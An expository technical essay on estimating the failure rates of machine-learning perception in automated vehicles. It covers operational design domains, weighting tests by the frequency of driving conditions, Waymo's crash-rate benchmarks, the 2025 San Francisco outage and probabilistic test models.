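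Independence is also hard to achieve. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper, notes that operational data from these vehicles can be clustered by route or weather. For example, if a lens tends to stay either clear or wet with droplets for a whole night, a team that tests on five rainy nights has a 24% chance of never seeing a wet lens, even if the vehicle passes thousands of pedestrians. Those encounters would provide only five independent observations of the lens.

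Conditions must also stay the same throughout the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes a constant failure rate only for a finalised vehicle in an unchanging environment, and treats a move to another country or a major software update as a change in the rate. A fleet that needs eight years to collect its evidence is unlikely to meet either assumption, because developers retrain their networks much more often and traffic changes too.

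### Using old evidence in a new place

Statisticians have looked for ways to reuse some of the earlier evidence when a vehicle moves to a new area. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a method for systems whose test profile differs from the profile in use. A crude bound of the same kind follows directly from the weighted average.

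Suppose a better detector than the one in the example has no misses in 3,000 encounters in town A, so its limit there is 1 per 1,000. Rainy nights are four times as frequent in town B as in town A, and no other cell's frequency increases by a larger factor. The overall failure rate in town B is therefore at most four times the rate in town A, whatever the failure rates in the cells are, so the limit for town B is 4 per 1,000.

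This calculation requires the frequencies in both towns, but not the failure rate of any cell. It also assumes that a rainy night is equally difficult in either town. If town B had a condition that never occurred in town A, such as snow, the factor would be infinite and the old evidence would give no limit.

A team that doesn't know how often each of the four cells occurs can still limit the failure rate by dividing its tests equally among them. In any town, a cell's share can be at most four times its tested share, so n tests without a failure give a limit of 12/n for every possible mixture of the four. For a given number of tests, however, the limit grows in proportion to the number of cells. With the 262,080 cells counted earlier, a limit of 1 per 1,000 would require about 786 million tests without a failure.

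In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They treat the target operational domain as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, whereas the ISO standard defines it as a set of conditions.

Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution expressing what an assessor believes before seeing the evidence. An assessor would find it hard to justify one exact prior, so the method requires only a few constraints on the prior and reports the lowest confidence produced by any prior that satisfies them. In the numerical example, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability per scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor wants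 to support the claim that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Evidence from the old conditions therefore has some value, but each scenario counts for much less than one from the new conditions, even when the assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are easier.

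The weak point is the 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues motivate it by supposing that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, but they don't derive it from those shares. A lower share of adverse conditions also doesn't guarantee a lower failure rate, so the assessor has to know which adverse conditions become rarer. Suppose "adverse" means anything other than a dry day. Then 35% of encounters in town A are adverse. In a third town with 10% dry nights, 5% rainy days and 15% rainy nights, only 30% are adverse, but the detector from the first example would miss 4.25 pedestrians per 1,000 there, against 2.75 in town A.

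### Waymo's dynamic benchmarks

The same weighted average measurably affects real crash statistics. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. A simple county average may not be a fair comparison, because Waymo's cars don't drive in the same places or at the same hours as other traffic.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the human crash rate would be if people drove where Waymo's cars drive. The researchers divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, into map squares of about 1.3 square kilometres. They calculated a human crash rate for each square from police reports and traffic counts, then averaged these rates, weighting each square by its share of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles. In the notation above, r(a) is the human crash rate in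 a square and p(a) is its share of those miles.

In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. In Maricopa County it rose from 4.31 to 4.91. The size of the change also depended on the severity of the crash:

| Crashes counted | San Francisco | Maricopa County | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | +38% | +14% | +21% |
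| Any reported injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag deployed | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Suspected serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Any death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

The figures for deaths rest on few crashes, and their confidence intervals include no change at all.

An adjustment of this size can reverse a conclusion. A hypothetical fleet with 7 crashes per million miles in San Francisco would have a crash rate 19% higher than the unadjusted human benchmark but 13% lower than the adjusted one. Both comparisons use the same streets, and Waymo's driving covered all of San Francisco, so a list of permitted roads could not explain the difference.

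All the researchers work for Waymo, and a higher human benchmark makes its cars look safer. But the crash and traffic data are public, and the method doesn't always favour the company. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and there the adjustment lowered the benchmark. The benchmark rose above the county average only as the service expanded into the busier north-east. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, use this history in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* to argue that anyone comparing crash rates must match the driving by place and time. They point out that the federal reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders often can't calculate a rate, let alone reweight it.

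Chen and colleagues separately adjusted for time of day in San Francisco. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and crashes per mile in those hours were 25% above the daily average. Weighting by Waymo's hours raised the rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. The change for other severities ranged from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase.

The traffic counts for map squares didn't include the time of day, so the study had marginal frequencies for place and time but no joint frequencies, and could not combine the two adjustments. Multiplying 1.38 by 1.07 gives an increase of about 48%, but this would be right only if place and time affected crashes independently and Waymo's hours were the same in every neighbourhood. If Waymo's late-night trips cluster around bars in the north-east, the true figure could be higher.

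Chen and colleagues warn that a square may contain unmeasured differences that affect the crash rate, such as the mix of main roads and side streets. They expect large squares to pull the adjusted benchmark towards the county average. Smaller squares would reduce the problem, but the available crash locations and traffic counts are too imprecise for that.

### The San Francisco power cut

The weighted average treats the failure rate in each cell as fixed, however often the cell occurs. This assumption is reasonable for a network that processes each image separately, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that it can be wrong for a whole fleet.

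The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion, although the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

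Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

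During those eleven hours the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car was classed as unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 retrievals, and SFCTA (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but with 829 vehicles in the area this must be the number of stops.)

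These figures don't give a failure rate per dark signal. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the 7,000 signals include only those its cars crossed successfully. The city's director of emergency management told a March 2026 hearing that problems with the vehicles began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, while Waymo describes several hours of normal operation. The claim that the cars coped well until the requests piled up therefore rests mainly on Waymo's own account.

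If that account is right, the chance of a long wait at a dark signal depended on how many other cars were at dark signals at the same time. As an invented example, suppose a team of remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, they keep up and cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by half, to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by 2 every minute, so after an hour there are 120 cars in the queue and the next one waits 12 minutes.

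In the formula, this means that r(a) depends on p(a). A tester who sent one car to a thousand dark signals on a thousand different days could correctly measure a very low failure rate for those days. But multiplying that rate by the number of dark signals in a city-wide outage would give far too few failures. The average frequency over a year would not help either, because the failure rate depends on how many signals are dark at once, and a thousand dark signals spread over twelve months cause no queue.

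Waymo maintains that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that this may be hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent of the rest of the fleet.

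An ODD entry for dark traffic signals would have been "yes" both before and during the outage, since a single car could still handle a single dark signal. Waymo's changes address many signals going dark at once. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explained that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at every dark junction.

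Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the March hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders cannot calculate how many simultaneous requests would cause another backlog.

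## Ways of adding frequencies to the attributes

Engineers can add frequencies to an attribute list at different levels of detail, from a rough grade for each driving situation to a probability distribution over whole scenes, which a computer can use to draw tests. More detail narrows the range of possible failure rates but requires more data or more assumptions, and the assumptions are easy to overlook once they are built into a model.

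### Exposure classes

Carmakers already grade how often situations occur. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers judge a possible malfunction by how severe the harm would be, how easily people could avoid it, and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. They grade the last of these, called exposure, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). The combined grades determine how strict the development process must be.

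Exposure can be measured by duration or frequency. By duration, E2 covers situations that take up less than 1% of operating time, E3 those between 1% and 10%, and E4 those above 10%. By frequency, the classes run from situations that most drivers meet less than once a year to those that occur on almost every drive. A car that crosses a railway line on every trip spends only seconds on the tracks, so the crossing is E4 by frequency but at most E2 by duration. Frequency is the better measure if driving onto the tracks triggers the failure, while duration is better if the fault could appear at any moment but is dangerous only on the tracks.

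The German automotive industry association, VDA (2023), sells a catalogue of driving situations, VDA 702, which gives exposure classes by duration and by frequency. Experts choose the classes after evaluating various data sources. VDA does not claim that the catalogue is complete, and it mainly covers ordinary cars, excluding taxis. It may therefore be a poor fit for robotaxis. Waymo's cars, for example, do a far larger share of their driving in the evening than human drivers do.

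Kaiser, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, treat the four classes as an ordinal scale, with an order but no fixed distances between classes. An E4 situation might take up 11% of driving or 90%. If shares of encounters are treated as shares of operating time, dry days and dry nights in town A from the previous section would both be E4, and rainy days and rainy nights would both be E3. A developer who knew only these classes and the detector's four miss rates could conclude that the detector misses between 1.5 and 5.3 pedestrians per 1,000. In town B all four cells are E4, and the range is 3.4 to 14.8. Both ranges are narrower than the 1 to 20 that follows from the ODD alone, but they overlap, and the range for town B is about twice as wide as the one derived from its two marginal frequencies.

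The classes also describe only situations that people can name. A class for driving at night in the rain includes every image recorded in those conditions, whether the lens is clear or covered in droplets. This was not a problem for the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers, because a brake failure on a wet night is equally dangerous whatever colour coat a pedestrian is wearing. But a perception network may detect a pedestrian in a light coat and miss one in a dark coat.

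### A probability for every attribute cell

The most detailed of these methods is the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which Wiesbrock describes in full in a September 2026 report. An ontology lists the kinds of thing that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relationships between them. Wiesbrock uses only ontologies that divide the ODD into separate attribute cells, so that every situation belongs to exactly one. A PEON adds a probability to each cell.

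Frequencies are easy to add for the classifier of cats and dogs. Dogs make up 3/7 of the animals in German pictures, and if a third of the dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. The two testers who measured accuracies of 94% and 86%, when the true accuracy was 90.7%, had chosen their pictures without such a model.

Nobody can fill in hundreds of thousands of cells by hand, so the usual approach is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each property to those that depend on it. Each property has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the properties it depends on. If temperature has five classes and depends on the season (four values) and the period of the day (five values), its table has 20 rows of four independent probabilities, or 80 in all. Splitting one temperature class in two changes every row, as well as the table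 of every property that depends on temperature. Wiesbrock considers such tables impossible to maintain for a whole ODD.

A person writing a PEON instead supplies the marginal frequency of each property and a short description of each dependency, and software computes the tables. Many marginal frequencies are available from weather services, railway institutes or public statistics. Some properties follow a known distribution. Wind speeds in Germany, for example, follow a Weibull distribution, which has two parameters. If the shape is 2 and the scale is 5 m/s (invented values), winds above 10 m/s occur 1.8% of the time. If the writer later lowers the threshold for "strong wind" from 10 to 8 m/s, the software recalculates the share as 7.7% without new data.

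### From marginal frequencies to joint ones

As with rain and darkness in town A, the marginal frequencies do not determine the joint frequencies. Mathematicians call any joint distribution with the required marginals a coupling. Wiesbrock's descriptions of dependencies are rules for choosing one of the many possible couplings.

The simplest rule is a logical constraint, such as "it does not snow in warm weather". Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. If the two were independent, snow would fall in warm weather 3.5% of the time. With the constraint, all the snow falls in the cold, cold weather without snow takes up 25% of the time, and warm weather takes up the remaining 70%. Both marginals are unchanged. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give a general formula for this case. It requires snow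 to be no more common than cold weather, since otherwise some of the probabilities would be negative. (The condition printed with the formula is that the two shares add up to at most 1, which is not enough. Snow at 60% and cold at 30% would satisfy it.)

Looser dependencies, such as the tendency for midday to be warmer than night, need another rule. The author writes a function that gives the typical temperature for each time of day, and the software looks for the coupling that stays as close to this function as the marginals allow. This is an optimal transport problem, a type of problem that originally concerned moving piles of earth with the least work. Here the "work" is the probability placed away from the function, multiplied by its distance from the function.

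Take three equally long periods, and suppose that it is cold 50% of the time, mild 30% and warm 20%. The author's function pairs night with cold, morning and evening with mild, and midday with warm. The marginals don't allow a perfect match, because there is too much cold weather. One solution is:

| Period | Cold | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Morning and evening | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
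| Midday | 0% | 13.3% | 20% |

The solution is often not unique with the plain distance in Wiesbrock's formula, although he describes it as generically unique. Another table has exactly the same total distance as the one above, but it has cold weather at midday 13.3% of the time, where the one above has none. If a camera performed badly on cold middays, the two tables would lead to different failure rates. Squaring the distances removes the tie in this example and selects the table above, so the choice of distance also affects the frequencies.

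Matching the classes as closely as possible usually makes the dependency too strict, so Wiesbrock adds noise. The software gives each pair of classes a starting weight of exp(−β(i − j)²), where i and j are the positions of the two classes in their order and β sets how strict the dependency is. It then rescales the rows and columns until the marginals are right again. At β = 0 the two properties are independent, and a very large β gives the closest match.

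Town A shows how much depends on β. Rain occurs in 15% of encounters and darkness in 25%, and the author states that rain tends to come at night. The rest follows from the choice of β:

| β | Share of rainy nights | Misses per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75% | 2.6 |
| 0.24 | 5.0% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9.4% | 3.4 |
| Very large | 15% | 4.15 |

The correct value is about 0.24, but finding it requires knowing how often rain and darkness coincide. The method therefore still needs joint data, though it reduces what the author has to estimate to one number per dependency. Wiesbrock suggests checking such parameters against records, for example with correlation tests. In larger tables, a single β and a simple function may also fit poorly.

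Once every dependency has a description, the software sorts the properties so that each comes after those it depends on, and computes their tables in that order. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network covering the whole ODD.

### The railway model

Wiesbrock's main example is automatic train operation. A track in the model has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The track is urban, regional, freight or high-speed, with a probability of 10% for urban and 40% for freight. A linear dependency makes long, nearly straight sections more likely on high-speed lines. The model also includes weather, four types of signal, stations, forests, and two roads with cars that cross the track.

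To produce a test, the software first samples an abstract description, such as "fast train, five sections, the first short and curved to the left". It then picks concrete values at random from the range that each word stands for. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, the train might travel at 87 km/h. A simulator can turn these values into images.

The model also assumes that all speeds between 50 and 150 km/h are equally likely when it draws one at random, though real trains probably spend more time near their usual cruising speeds. The same procedure would make half of all rain in the PAS 1883 "heavy rain" class fall at more than 28.8 mm/h, although real heavy rain is usually much closer to the lower limit of 7.6 mm/h.

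Some of the model's other simplifications affect the dangerous cases. The cars move independently of the train and don't slow down as they approach the crossing. How often a car is on the track when a train arrives depends on this behaviour, so the model could not supply that frequency. Wiesbrock presents the model as a demonstration. An earlier research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary PEON to create prototype tests for a railway object detector, but the method has yet to be tested thoroughly on a concrete AI system.

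### Rough models against combinatorial selection

The evidence that a PEON improves measurements comes from smaller experiments in 2024. Wiesbrock and various colleagues compared PEONs with combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of two, three or more attribute values and which Metzen and colleagues used on minivan images. Combinatorial testing can be good at finding errors, but it doesn't reproduce the frequencies of normal use.

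Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They selected test images using a small ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories, and kept all test sets the same size. As they required combinations of two, then three, then four attributes, the selection came closer to equal shares for every combination and resembled the training data less. The detector's measured quality no longer matched its usual figures.

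The other experiment used PETA, a dataset of pedestrians labelled with attributes, and a classification network whose developers stated an accuracy of about 95.5%. The researchers chose test sets in five ways:

- equal shares for every combination
- the marginal frequencies counted in PETA
- a random draw from PETA
- marginal frequencies estimated from public statistics and experience
- the estimated marginals plus estimated dependencies

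Equal shares gave an accuracy clearly different from the developers' figure. Marginal frequencies brought the result much closer, and it made little difference whether they came from the dataset or from estimates. Adding dependencies improved the match further. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, conclude from such comparisons that the statistics of the test data strongly influence the result.

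All five test sets, however, came from PETA's training images, so the 95.5% describes that dataset. The experiment shows that a rough model can recover the average of a known collection of pictures, but not that it would match the pedestrians in a particular street, which is harder. *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies a basis for systematic testing of ML-based systems* (Wiesbrock and Grossmann, 2024, published through SAE) is closer to the subject of ADSs because it adds probabilities to existing ontologies of driving scenarios.

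Wiesbrock draws the stronger conclusion that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, but the invented towns provide a counterexample. A team that tested for town B with the frequencies of town A would estimate 2.75 misses per 1,000 encounters, while the true rate is 5.95. Equal weights would give a much closer estimate of 7.0. A rough model helps if it has smaller errors than equal weighting, and a team can check this only with some data from the place where the vehicle will drive.

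### How many tests are enough

Because a PEON gives the tests a known distribution, ordinary statistics can determine when to stop testing. Suppose the failure probability must stay below a limit p₀, and the team expects its true value p to be about half that. Wiesbrock gives the number of tests as:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and β (not the noise parameter above) is the chance of accepting one that is only at the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a chance of 5%. A large β lets an unsafe system through, so β is the error to guard against most carefully here, whereas in many statistical tests it is α.

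With both chances at 5%, a limit of 1% requires about 3,100 tests. Wiesbrock gives the example of a safety requirement that a system detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks. The formula then requires about 31.5 million tests, each drawn from the model and correctly labelled. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation.

Wiesbrock and Großmann work through a less demanding case, in which the claimed failure rate is 5%, give or take half a percentage point. They require more than 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. A system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would meet this requirement about half the time, so the requirement mainly rejects systems that are clearly worse than claimed.

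A team can reduce the number of tests it needs by testing difficult cells more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for this. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in a cell proportional to its frequency times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the cell's failure rate. In town A, this would put 15% of the tests on rainy nights, instead of 5%, and give the same precision with 24% fewer tests. The 2024 report omits the square root. Its version would put 36% of the tests on rainy nights and give exactly the same precision as the same number of tests allocated in proportion to frequency.

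Testers can also reweight existing test results, provided they have tests in every cell that occurs in use, but this makes the estimate less precise. The tester who photographed 900 cats and 100 dogs can correct the result to the true 90.7%, but the 100 dogs then carry 43% of the weight. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±3.1 percentage points, and is only as precise as an estimate from about 325 representative pictures.

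An average over the whole ODD may also be the wrong target. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which is the permitted limit. Wiesbrock argues that the system must meet the limit for each group, and a PEON can provide the distribution of all other attributes for people with a given skin colour. The team then needs enough tests for each group.

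### The uniformity hypothesis

In conventional testing, engineers assume that all values in one class are equally good at revealing a fault. For a braking system, either 3.1 km/h or 4.9 km/h might represent the class from 0 to 5 km/h. Wiesbrock adapts this assumption into a uniformity hypothesis for PEONs, under which the author should keep dividing a cell of the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples in it.

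The hypothesis matters because, when a PEON produces tests, the software draws concrete values uniformly within each cell and a simulator fills in the rest. This gives the right failure rate only if the choice within the cell makes no difference. If a team instead drew its images within each cell from real driving, unequal failure rates would do no harm, since the difficult images would appear as often as on the road.

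Taken literally, the hypothesis holds for a cell only if the network gets every image in it right or every image wrong. A trained network gives the same answer to the same image each time, so the failure rate of any single image is either 0 or 1. The hypothesis makes sense only for groups of images, such as pedestrians in dark coats and those in light ones. The pedestrian experiments described earlier found differences of up to 21 percentage points between such groups within one ODD description.

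A team can test for these differences by splitting a cell along some property and comparing the halves, but it has to think of the right property to split by. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in one half and 3% in the other, the team needs about 1,500 tests in that cell for an 80% chance of finding the difference. If the rates are 0.5 and 1.5 per million, it needs about 31 million tests.

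Wiesbrock concedes that systematic refinement is "hardly possible" with realistic resources, and advises modelling as finely as possible. But each property added to make the cells finer needs a marginal frequency and perhaps a dependency. The hypothesis is therefore better understood as a direction for improvement than as a rule for when to stop. Knowledge of how AI components fail could help to choose which properties to add. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) outlines a method that combines a probabilistic model of the ODD with an analysis of the AI's failure modes and a model of the system's fitness for its purpose.

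### Scenes written as programs

Probabilistic scene languages also define a distribution, but over concrete scenes instead of cells. The best known is Scenic, by Daniel Fremont and colleagues. A short Scenic program might place a car somewhere on a road and a pedestrian 5 to 50 metres ahead of it, with a 10% chance of rain. Each run draws one scene, with exact positions and directions, and a simulator renders it as an image. Together, the program and the simulator define a distribution over images, which is needed to estimate a perception network's failure rate.

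The author can also impose requirements, for example that the pedestrian must be visible from the car. Scenes that break a requirement don't count, and this can change other frequencies without the author noticing. Suppose the program specifies rain in 10% of scenes, and the pedestrian is visible in 90% of the dry scenes and 60% of the rainy ones. Then only 6.9% of the remaining scenes are rainy. In a PEON, the marginal for rain would stay at 10%, because couplings preserve the marginals. The 6.9% figure is the correct share of rain for calculating the miss rate among visible pedestrians, but it is wrong as the share of driving time in rain.

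Everything the program doesn't specify comes from the simulator. If two of the 20 pedestrian models in its library wear dark coats, a program that picks a model at random will produce dark coats 10% of the time. Suppose that at night a detector misses 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians in dark coats and 10 of every 1,000 others. It would miss 14 per 1,000 in the simulation, but 30 per 1,000 in a town where half the pedestrians wear dark coats.

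The simulator also determines what darkness, headlights and raindrops look like. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, used the CARLA driving simulator to measure how far ahead a camera could detect another vehicle. The range was 204.8 metres by day and 135 metres at night. They took 150 metres as the minimum for driving at 130 km/h under the UN rules on lane keeping, so they excluded night driving at such speeds from the example ODD. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres. With brighter headlights or a noisier camera in the simulator, the camera's night range could have fallen on either side of the 150-metre limit, and the boundary of the ODD could have changed as a result.

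Rendered scenes are still useful for rare situations, which a fleet might take years to record. Developers can check whether failure rates on rendered scenes carry over to real ones by comparing real and rendered images from the same cell, at least for common cells. Good agreement on dry days is only weak evidence that the rates will also agree for wet lenses at night.

### Flight envelopes and data categories

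In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data that a learned component will receive, instead of from road scenarios. It describes an ODD by parameters, their permitted ranges and, "when relevant", distributions of how often values occur over a period of time.

Their terms differ from those used for cars. Their operational domain specifies all the foreseeable conditions for the whole aircraft. The ODD of each subsystem that uses machine learning covers part of that domain, and the domain of the learned model inside the subsystem may be smaller still. The parameters can include brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors, and the health of the system, such as whether it must cope with worn or failed sensors. PAS 1883 has no entries for these, although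 they directly affect an image.

The worked example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should function. A component for take-off covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. There isn't enough data on take-offs below sea level to train the model, so the model's ODD starts at sea level and the surrounding component has to handle anything lower. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so their use would reveal either that the component is restricted to other aircraft or that a requirement is missing.

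Kaakai and colleagues sort data by their position. Nominal data lie in the interior of the distribution, edge cases on a boundary and corner cases where boundaries meet. Outliers lie outside the ODD. "Novelty" data lie inside the ODD as defined by the listed parameters, but would lie outside it if a missing parameter were added. The novelty category names the problem of unlisted properties, but engineers can recognise such data only after they discover what was missing.

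The categories are more useful for choosing tests than for describing frequencies. Under a continuous distribution, a take-off at exactly Mach 0.4 has probability zero, yet engineers should test near that speed. The flight envelope, like a car's ODD, defines a region without frequencies. Engineers would need the optional distributions to estimate a failure rate, and the example doesn't include any.

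The work was meant as a basis for guidance from committees of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE. Airlines and aircraft makers may obtain the distributions more easily than carmakers, because flights follow recorded routes between known airports. But a vision system for landing would also need frequencies for haze, runway markings and everything else that appears in its camera images.

### How much driving falls inside an ODD

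Frequencies can also answer a simpler question that buyers care about, which is how often they will be able to use the system. Kaiser and colleagues treat an ODD as a set of attribute combinations and define metrics on it. Their example ODD allows two of three road types, every kind of weather except fog out of five, and lane widths from 2.5 to 4 metres out of a range from 2 to 4. Multiplying these shares gives 2/3 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 40% of the space of possibilities. (This leaves out a further condition, at least two lanes, because the example sets no upper limit on the number of lanes.)

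The 40% measures the ODD's size, and it changes if someone adds a road type to the ontology. Calculating the share of driving that the ODD covers requires weighting the values by how often they occur. If fog is equally common on all roads, a driver who spends 70% of the time on the permitted roads, meets fog 1% of the time and never encounters a narrow lane could use the system about 69% of the time. A courier who spends 90% of the time on city streets could use it less than 10% of the time.

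The weights may be shares of time or of distance, and the two can differ a lot. If a car spends 20% of its time on motorways at 100 km/h and the rest on other roads at 40 km/h, motorways account for 38% of the distance it travels. A manufacturer of a motorway driving system could correctly advertise either figure.

Kaiser and colleagues apply such a metric to a sample trip and compare the theoretical availability of systems with different ODDs. The calculation needs only a recorded route, the conditions along it and the yes-or-no test. It requires no model of the images or failure rate, so availability is much easier to calculate than any quantity a PEON provides. It is also less informative about safety, since a shuttle that never leaves its ODD has an availability of 100% in both town A and town B. ASAM similarly intends OpenODD to make it possible to quantify exposure to attribute values.

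Availability measured on a single trip can be misleading, because a commute in July contains no snow. Two trips with the same availability can also be very different to drive. On an hour's journey, a system with 90% availability might hand over once for six minutes or twelve times for 30 seconds each, and every handover is a chance for something to go wrong. Kaiser and colleagues suggest counting these "ODD gaps" separately. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)*, a 2020 article on safety metrics, likewise includes how often a vehicle is forced out of its ODD.

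## Using attributes to plan data collection and to check inputs on the road

A list of attributes is useful even when nobody knows how often each condition occurs. Engineers can use it to decide where to record, to label the recordings and to find the conditions that are missing from their data. Once a vehicle is in service, its software can check the same attributes to determine whether the vehicle may keep driving.

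### Planning what to record

Suppose a shuttle's ODD permits town streets by day and night, in rain up to 10 mm/h. The team has driven for 400 hours and tagged every hour with the light and the rainfall:

| | Dry | Rain below 2.5 mm/h | Rain from 2.5 to 10 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 310 hours | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| Night | 62 hours | 3 hours | 0 hours |

The team can use the empty cell to decide what to record next. The ODD permits heavier rain at night and the detector has had no examples of it, so the gap matters whether such nights are common or rare. Their frequency affects how much driving it takes to fill the gap. If heavier rain at night takes up 0.2% of hours, a team driving at random times would need 10,000 hours to collect 20 hours of it. A team that used weather forecasts to choose when to drive would need far fewer.

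A filled cell can still contain little variety. The three hours of light rain at night might all come from one evening on one street. Abrecht and colleagues advise recording in varied real situations, which helps with this problem. Recording on twenty wet evenings in town would capture different coats, puddles and shop windows without anyone having to list them, whereas a test track would show the same few mannequins each time. Tracks and simulators are still needed for situations too dangerous to stage in traffic. Abrecht and colleagues accept that some gap between the data and the ODD will always remain.

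Attributes also help to find data outside the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared 12,212 synthetic runway images with an ODD for camera-based landing and excluded 36% of them from training because the aircraft's position or angle was outside the ODD.

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a five-step procedure for matching a dataset to an ODD:

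1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. Identify its dimensions, such as road type, weather and other vehicles.
3. Write it formally as a set of scenarios.
4. Compare an existing dataset with the dimensions.
5. Remove the recordings that the scenarios don't need, and add any that are missing.

Logical constraints rule out scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway, so that nobody tries to find data for them. These constraints need care because they could also rule out rare but real events, such as pedestrians on a freeway.

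Rabe wants to check whether every scenario has data, whether there is enough of it, and whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. The ODD is enough to find scenarios with no data. How much data each scenario needs depends on how varied it is and how reliable the detector has to be. Measuring bias requires known frequencies, which an ODD doesn't contain.

The procedure is part of a doctoral project, and Rabe has not yet tested it on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. The aim is to shrink datasets without making the networks trained on them worse. That may be difficult, because recordings with identical tags can differ in all the details that Abrecht and colleagues want to capture. For example, a team that keeps 100 of 1,000 similar recordings might discard the only one that shows a man on crutches.

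### Oversampling rare conditions

Training normally minimises the average error over all the training images, and each image counts equally. In town A from the earlier example, 65% of encounters with pedestrians happen on dry days and 5% on rainy nights. If the training data have the same proportions, an improvement on dry days counts 13 times as much as an equal improvement on rainy nights.

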